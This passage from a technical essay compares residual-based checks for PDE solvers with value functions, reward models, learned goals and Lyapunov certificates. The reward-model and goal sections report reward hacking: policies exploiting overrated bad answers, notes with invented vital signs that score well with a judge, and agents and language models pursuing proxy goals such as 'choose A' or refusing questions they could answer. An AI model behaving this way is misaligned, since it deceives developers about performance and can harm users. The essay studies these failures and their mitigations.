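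It is not clear whether a neural network helped to find that profile. Most completed proofs of this kind have started from classical numerical methods. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026), a computer-assisted proof, describes networks as a promising alternative for finding the approximate solution. A separate calculation would still have to bound the residual and the linearisation.

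## The same question for value functions, reward models and learned goals

Many other models are trained on an objective that differs from what their users want. The objective may be small on the training samples but not elsewhere, a small value may not limit the error that matters, or several different behaviours may satisfy the objective equally well. Value functions, reward models and the goals that agents learn can each fail in at least one of these ways.

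### Value functions and the Bellman residual

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, by rewarding some of its actions. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A reward k steps later counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100.

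The true values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value now equals the immediate reward r plus γ times the expected value at the next step. For a candidate Q, the Bellman residual is

B(s, a) = Q(s, a) − r − γ·E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and E is the average over everything that might happen next. Let Δ be the value error, the difference between Q and the true values. Subtracting the equation for the true values gives

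B(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ·E[Δ(s′, a′)].

The size of Δ(s, a) is therefore at most max|B| + γ·max|Δ|. This also holds where Δ is largest, so

max|Δ| ≤ max|B| / (1 − γ).

This is a stability estimate in the uniform norm, and it implies that the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. But the constant is 100 when γ = 0.99. Adding 1 to every true value reaches the bound, because the left side of the equation rises by 1 and the right side by 0.99, leaving a residual of only 0.01.

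*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares this offset with errors of +1 and −1 assigned at random. The values are equally wrong in both cases, but with random signs the average size of the residual is 1, a hundred times larger. The paper proves that an average residual of this size is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. A user therefore cannot tell from the residuals which of two value functions is more accurate.

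Looking two steps ahead can reduce the constant. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) mix the one-step and two-step residuals. Using the two-step residual alone lowers the constant from 100 to about 50. However, the constant offset then leaves a residual of 0.0199 instead of 0.01, so the bound on that error is unchanged. Biswas and colleagues caution that a smaller constant does not guarantee a more accurate estimate.

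### When the data leave out what the policy would do

The estimate requires the residual at every state and action, but training measures it only on the transitions in a dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.99, a value function that assigns 99 to the first state and 100 to the second has zero residual on that step. No recorded step starts from the second state, so the data can't show that its value of 100 is wrong.

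These wrong values can vary slowly, so a limit on steepness would not exclude them. This is like a differential equation without its initial condition.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested two training methods on five simulated robots. For each robot, they took a policy learned by an earlier agent and estimated its values from recorded behaviour, with varying amounts of noise in the actions. The first method, Bellman residual minimisation, reduces the mean squared residual directly. The second, fitted Q-evaluation, uses a frozen copy of the network to calculate r + γQ(s′, a′), trains the network to match the results, then updates the copy and repeats. The table gives the results for the humanoid robot on test data, with value error relative to the average true value.

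| Noise level | Squared residual, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Squared residual, fitted Q | Value error, fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

At the highest noise level, residual minimisation's squared residual was almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was six times larger. Testing on fresh data does not reveal the problem, because the data come from the same noisy behaviour and leave out the actions the policy would take next.

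The residual was more informative when the data came from the policy itself. In that case, among networks trained by the same method, those with smaller residuals tended to have smaller value errors. This suggests that missing data is the main problem, although the hidden offset remains a problem when comparing different methods.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an assumption that closes the gap between residual and error. The policy must visit no combination of state and action more than C times as often as it appears in the data, with later visits counting for less. The error in the policy's estimated total reward is then at most √C/(1 − γ) times the root-mean-square residual over the data. With C = 100, γ = 0.99 and a residual of 0.01, the bound is 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total is at most 100, so the guarantee is usable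 but loose. If the policy does something that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Biswas and colleagues prove a corresponding uniqueness result. They test a residual by multiplying it by various test functions and averaging each product over the data. If the residual is continuous and the data cover the whole state space, only the true value function makes the average zero for every test function. They warn that small averages for the limited set of test functions used in practice do not guarantee a small value error.

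### Random transitions and unstable iterations

A program can calculate a PINN's residual exactly at any point, but it may not be able to calculate a Bellman residual exactly when the next state is random. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, the true values of A and B are 0 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.99. The Bellman equation averages over both next states, so the true values have zero residual. But a recorded transition shows only A or only B, and the two sides of the equation then differ by 0.99. The true values therefore have a mean squared difference of 0.98 at this step, while a wrong candidate that assigns 1 to both A and B can have a mean squared difference of zero.

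The simulated robots move deterministically, so this effect cannot explain the results in the table. When transitions are random, Jiang and Xie describe a correction that trains a second function to estimate the extra variance, then subtracts that estimate. The correction works only if the second function can represent the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every candidate.

Fitted Q-evaluation has a different weakness. It can diverge even with unlimited data and a class of functions that includes the true values, a result that Jiang and Xie credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Suppose there are two states, where the first leads to the second and the second leads back to itself. Each candidate function assigns w to the first state and 2w to the second. There are no rewards, so w = 0 is correct. If the current weight is w, both targets are 2γw, and the least-squares fit gives a new weight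 of 1.2γw. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the error by 1.188. Minimising the residual would give w = 0 immediately.

To prevent divergence, Jiang and Xie assume that the class of functions also contains the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each of its members. Enlarging the class may make this assumption less accurate, because the class must then also contain the right-hand side for each new function.

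### Reward models

Developers often train language models to give answers that people rate highly. People cannot rate every answer, so developers fit a reward model to a limited set of ratings and then train the language model to score highly on it. They ultimately care about the regret, which is how far the trained language model's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that if the data distribution gives every possibility a positive probability, a small enough expected error in the reward model guarantees a small regret. It also proves that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to a large regret.

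Choosing a single answer shows why both can be true. Let p be the lowest probability of any answer in the data, and let ε be the reward model's average error. The error on any one answer is then at most ε/p, so the true reward of the highest-scoring answer is within 2ε/p of the best. With a million equally likely answers, keeping this gap, called the regret, to a guaranteed maximum of 0.1 requires an average error of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

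To illustrate the negative theorem, suppose one bad answer has probability 0.0005 in the data. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. Every other answer has a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model predicts exactly. The average error is only 0.0005, but optimising the predicted reward selects the bad answer, with a regret of 0.9. A test on 1,000 newly rated answers from the same data would have a 61 per cent chance of missing the bad answer.

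Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties. With one common penalty, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βf), where f is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026, *How to post-train on a surrogate*).

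In their simplest model, good answers have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model overrates the bad ones. If it scores them +1 and they make up 0.1 per cent of the original outputs, its mean squared error over all the original outputs is only 0.004. With β = 10, optimisation then multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 22,000, which raises the share of bad outputs to 96 per cent.

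Optimisation therefore moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, including ones too rare for the ratings to cover. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, and concludes that prediction error on the original data is the wrong measure. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model during optimisation, giving more weight to rated answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

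### Choosing which answers to rate

Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret by β/2 times the variance of the reward model's error on the rated answers, multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability after optimisation to its probability among the rated answers, whether the optimisation uses the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. In the example with 0.1 per cent bad answers, the factor is about 957 and the bound is 19. The actual regret, including the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 1.6. The bound is loose, but it correctly indicates that an error of 0.004 does not ensure a small regret.

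To reduce the coverage factor, the researchers rate more of the answers that an optimised policy might produce. They tested this on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An automated judge scored the notes for completeness but overrated those with invented vital signs, such as an unmeasured blood pressure. The researchers used eight rated notes to correct the judge's instructions, then trained the model against the corrected judge. The ratings came from a stronger language model instead of physicians.

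| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Typical notes from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Notes chosen to cover optimised policies | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The completeness score rose for both trained models, so it did not show which one had become worse. The choice of notes made a large difference, but the guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this.

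A reward model doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The ratings have to determine which answer to a prompt is better, but not the absolute reward. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a bonus that depends on the prompt alone changes none of the comparisons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that such a bonus does not change the optimal policy either, so they subtract the average for each prompt before measuring the reward model's error, and bound the regret in terms of that error.

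### When several goals earn the same reward

Non-uniqueness is harmful when the solutions lead to different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations that an agent can remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

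The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found further examples in several domains and stressed that a correct specification does not prevent this failure. "Collect the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, just as two solutions of a differential equation both have zero residual, so training on more levels of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

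*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to rule out the wrong one. Suppose that the total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1 and that the goals conflict on 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may produce this agent. In an environment where the goals conflict on 99 per cent of levels, the same agent could lose up to 0.99 on average.

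Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is largest, much like training a PINN on the points with the largest residual. A policy that can observe which level it is in can in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most 0.01 on any mixture of the available levels.

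In the experiments, a simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese, which was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of training mazes. The regret-based methods taught it to find the cheese when only 1 per cent of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some worked at lower rates. When no training maze had the cheese elsewhere, the methods failed unless they could create such mazes by editing existing ones.

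The regret-based methods also depend on knowing the maximum possible reward on each level. One practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has obtained there so far, which can be too low. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. It did much better when a separate algorithm calculated the true maximum.

### More recent evidence on learned goals

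When the reward is consistent with several goals, something else in the training must determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs. The training reward did not specify which of the two to prefer, yet the agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

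Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, it kept its preferences from the first stage, even for features the second object lacked. They could also use a simple model to predict the preferences from the sequence of training tasks. The outcome therefore isn't arbitrary just because an objective has several solutions, although this evidence comes from small agents in toy mazes.

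Language models can also learn an unintended rule. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose by position. Every training label was correct, but "choose the right answer" and "choose A" both fit the labels.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a more extreme case. They trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions but fell from 40 per cent to zero when the same questions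 were labelled B. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had selected Alice's behaviour, which was to refuse.

The researchers deliberately put both characters into the model, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. They also analyse a simplified mixture of fixed policies under gradient training. Policies with less than the highest reward disappear. Among those tied for the highest reward, the policy with the largest initial share grows relative to the others as long as worse policies remain. The initial shares therefore influence which of the equally rewarded policies becomes dominant in this mixture.

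### Lyapunov functions

For some learned models, a check after training does guarantee the behaviour that the user wants. Engineers often need to show that a controlled system, such as a robot balancing upright, returns to rest after a disturbance. Let its state x obey x′ = F(x), where F includes the effect of the controller and x = 0 is the rest position. A Lyapunov function V is zero at rest and positive everywhere else in some region, and it decreases along every path of the system there:

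V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·F(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

If a bounded set of states with V(x) ≤ c lies inside the region, a path that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c. The path must also approach the rest position. Otherwise V would stay above some positive number and fall at a rate bounded away from zero, so it would eventually become negative.

For example, if x′ = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate of change of V is 2x·x′ = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1. Every path that starts between −1 and 1 therefore converges to zero. A path that starts at −1 or 1 stays there, and one that starts farther out moves away from zero, so no larger region has this property.

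For more complicated systems, a neural network can represent V. Training penalises violations of the inequalities at sample points, so a small loss, like a PINN's, does not rule out violations between those points. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) therefore uses a solver after training to verify the inequalities formally over a whole region, much as certification tools do for PINN residuals. If the check succeeds, the system is stable regardless of how the network was trained.

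Every V that satisfies the inequalities is a valid proof, so the trained network doesn't have to approximate any particular function, and neither uniqueness nor a stability constant is necessary. In the example, x² + 0.1x⁴ works just as well as x².

The check is difficult near x = 0 because V and its rate of change both approach zero there, and a solver with a numerical tolerance cannot determine their signs. At x = 0.001, the rate in the example is only −0.000002. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term to the network and analyse the neighbourhood of the rest position separately. In the example, a direct estimate is enough. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, the rate is at most −1.98x², which is negative except at zero.

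### Where the comparison with equation solvers stops

The Lyapunov guarantee requires a formula for F, and it applies to a real robot only as far as that formula describes the robot. For most behaviour that people want from learned models, such as giving honest answers or writing good clinical notes, nobody has an equation whose residual a program could evaluate on a new input.

This makes testing much harder. A PINN user can check the residual at a million new points without knowing the solution, whereas each new test of a reward model requires another trusted judgement. Testing a learned goal requires finding a situation in which the intended goal and the alternatives lead to different actions. The designers of a maze can create one by moving the cheese, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may not know which alternatives to consider.

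There is also no general stability constant that converts the error on rated answers into a limit on bad behaviour elsewhere. The coverage factor partly does this for reward models, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward. For value functions, the constant 1/(1 − γ) is known exactly, but it limits only the error in predicting the reward that the designers specified. A perfectly accurate value function for the wrong reward would still have zero residual.
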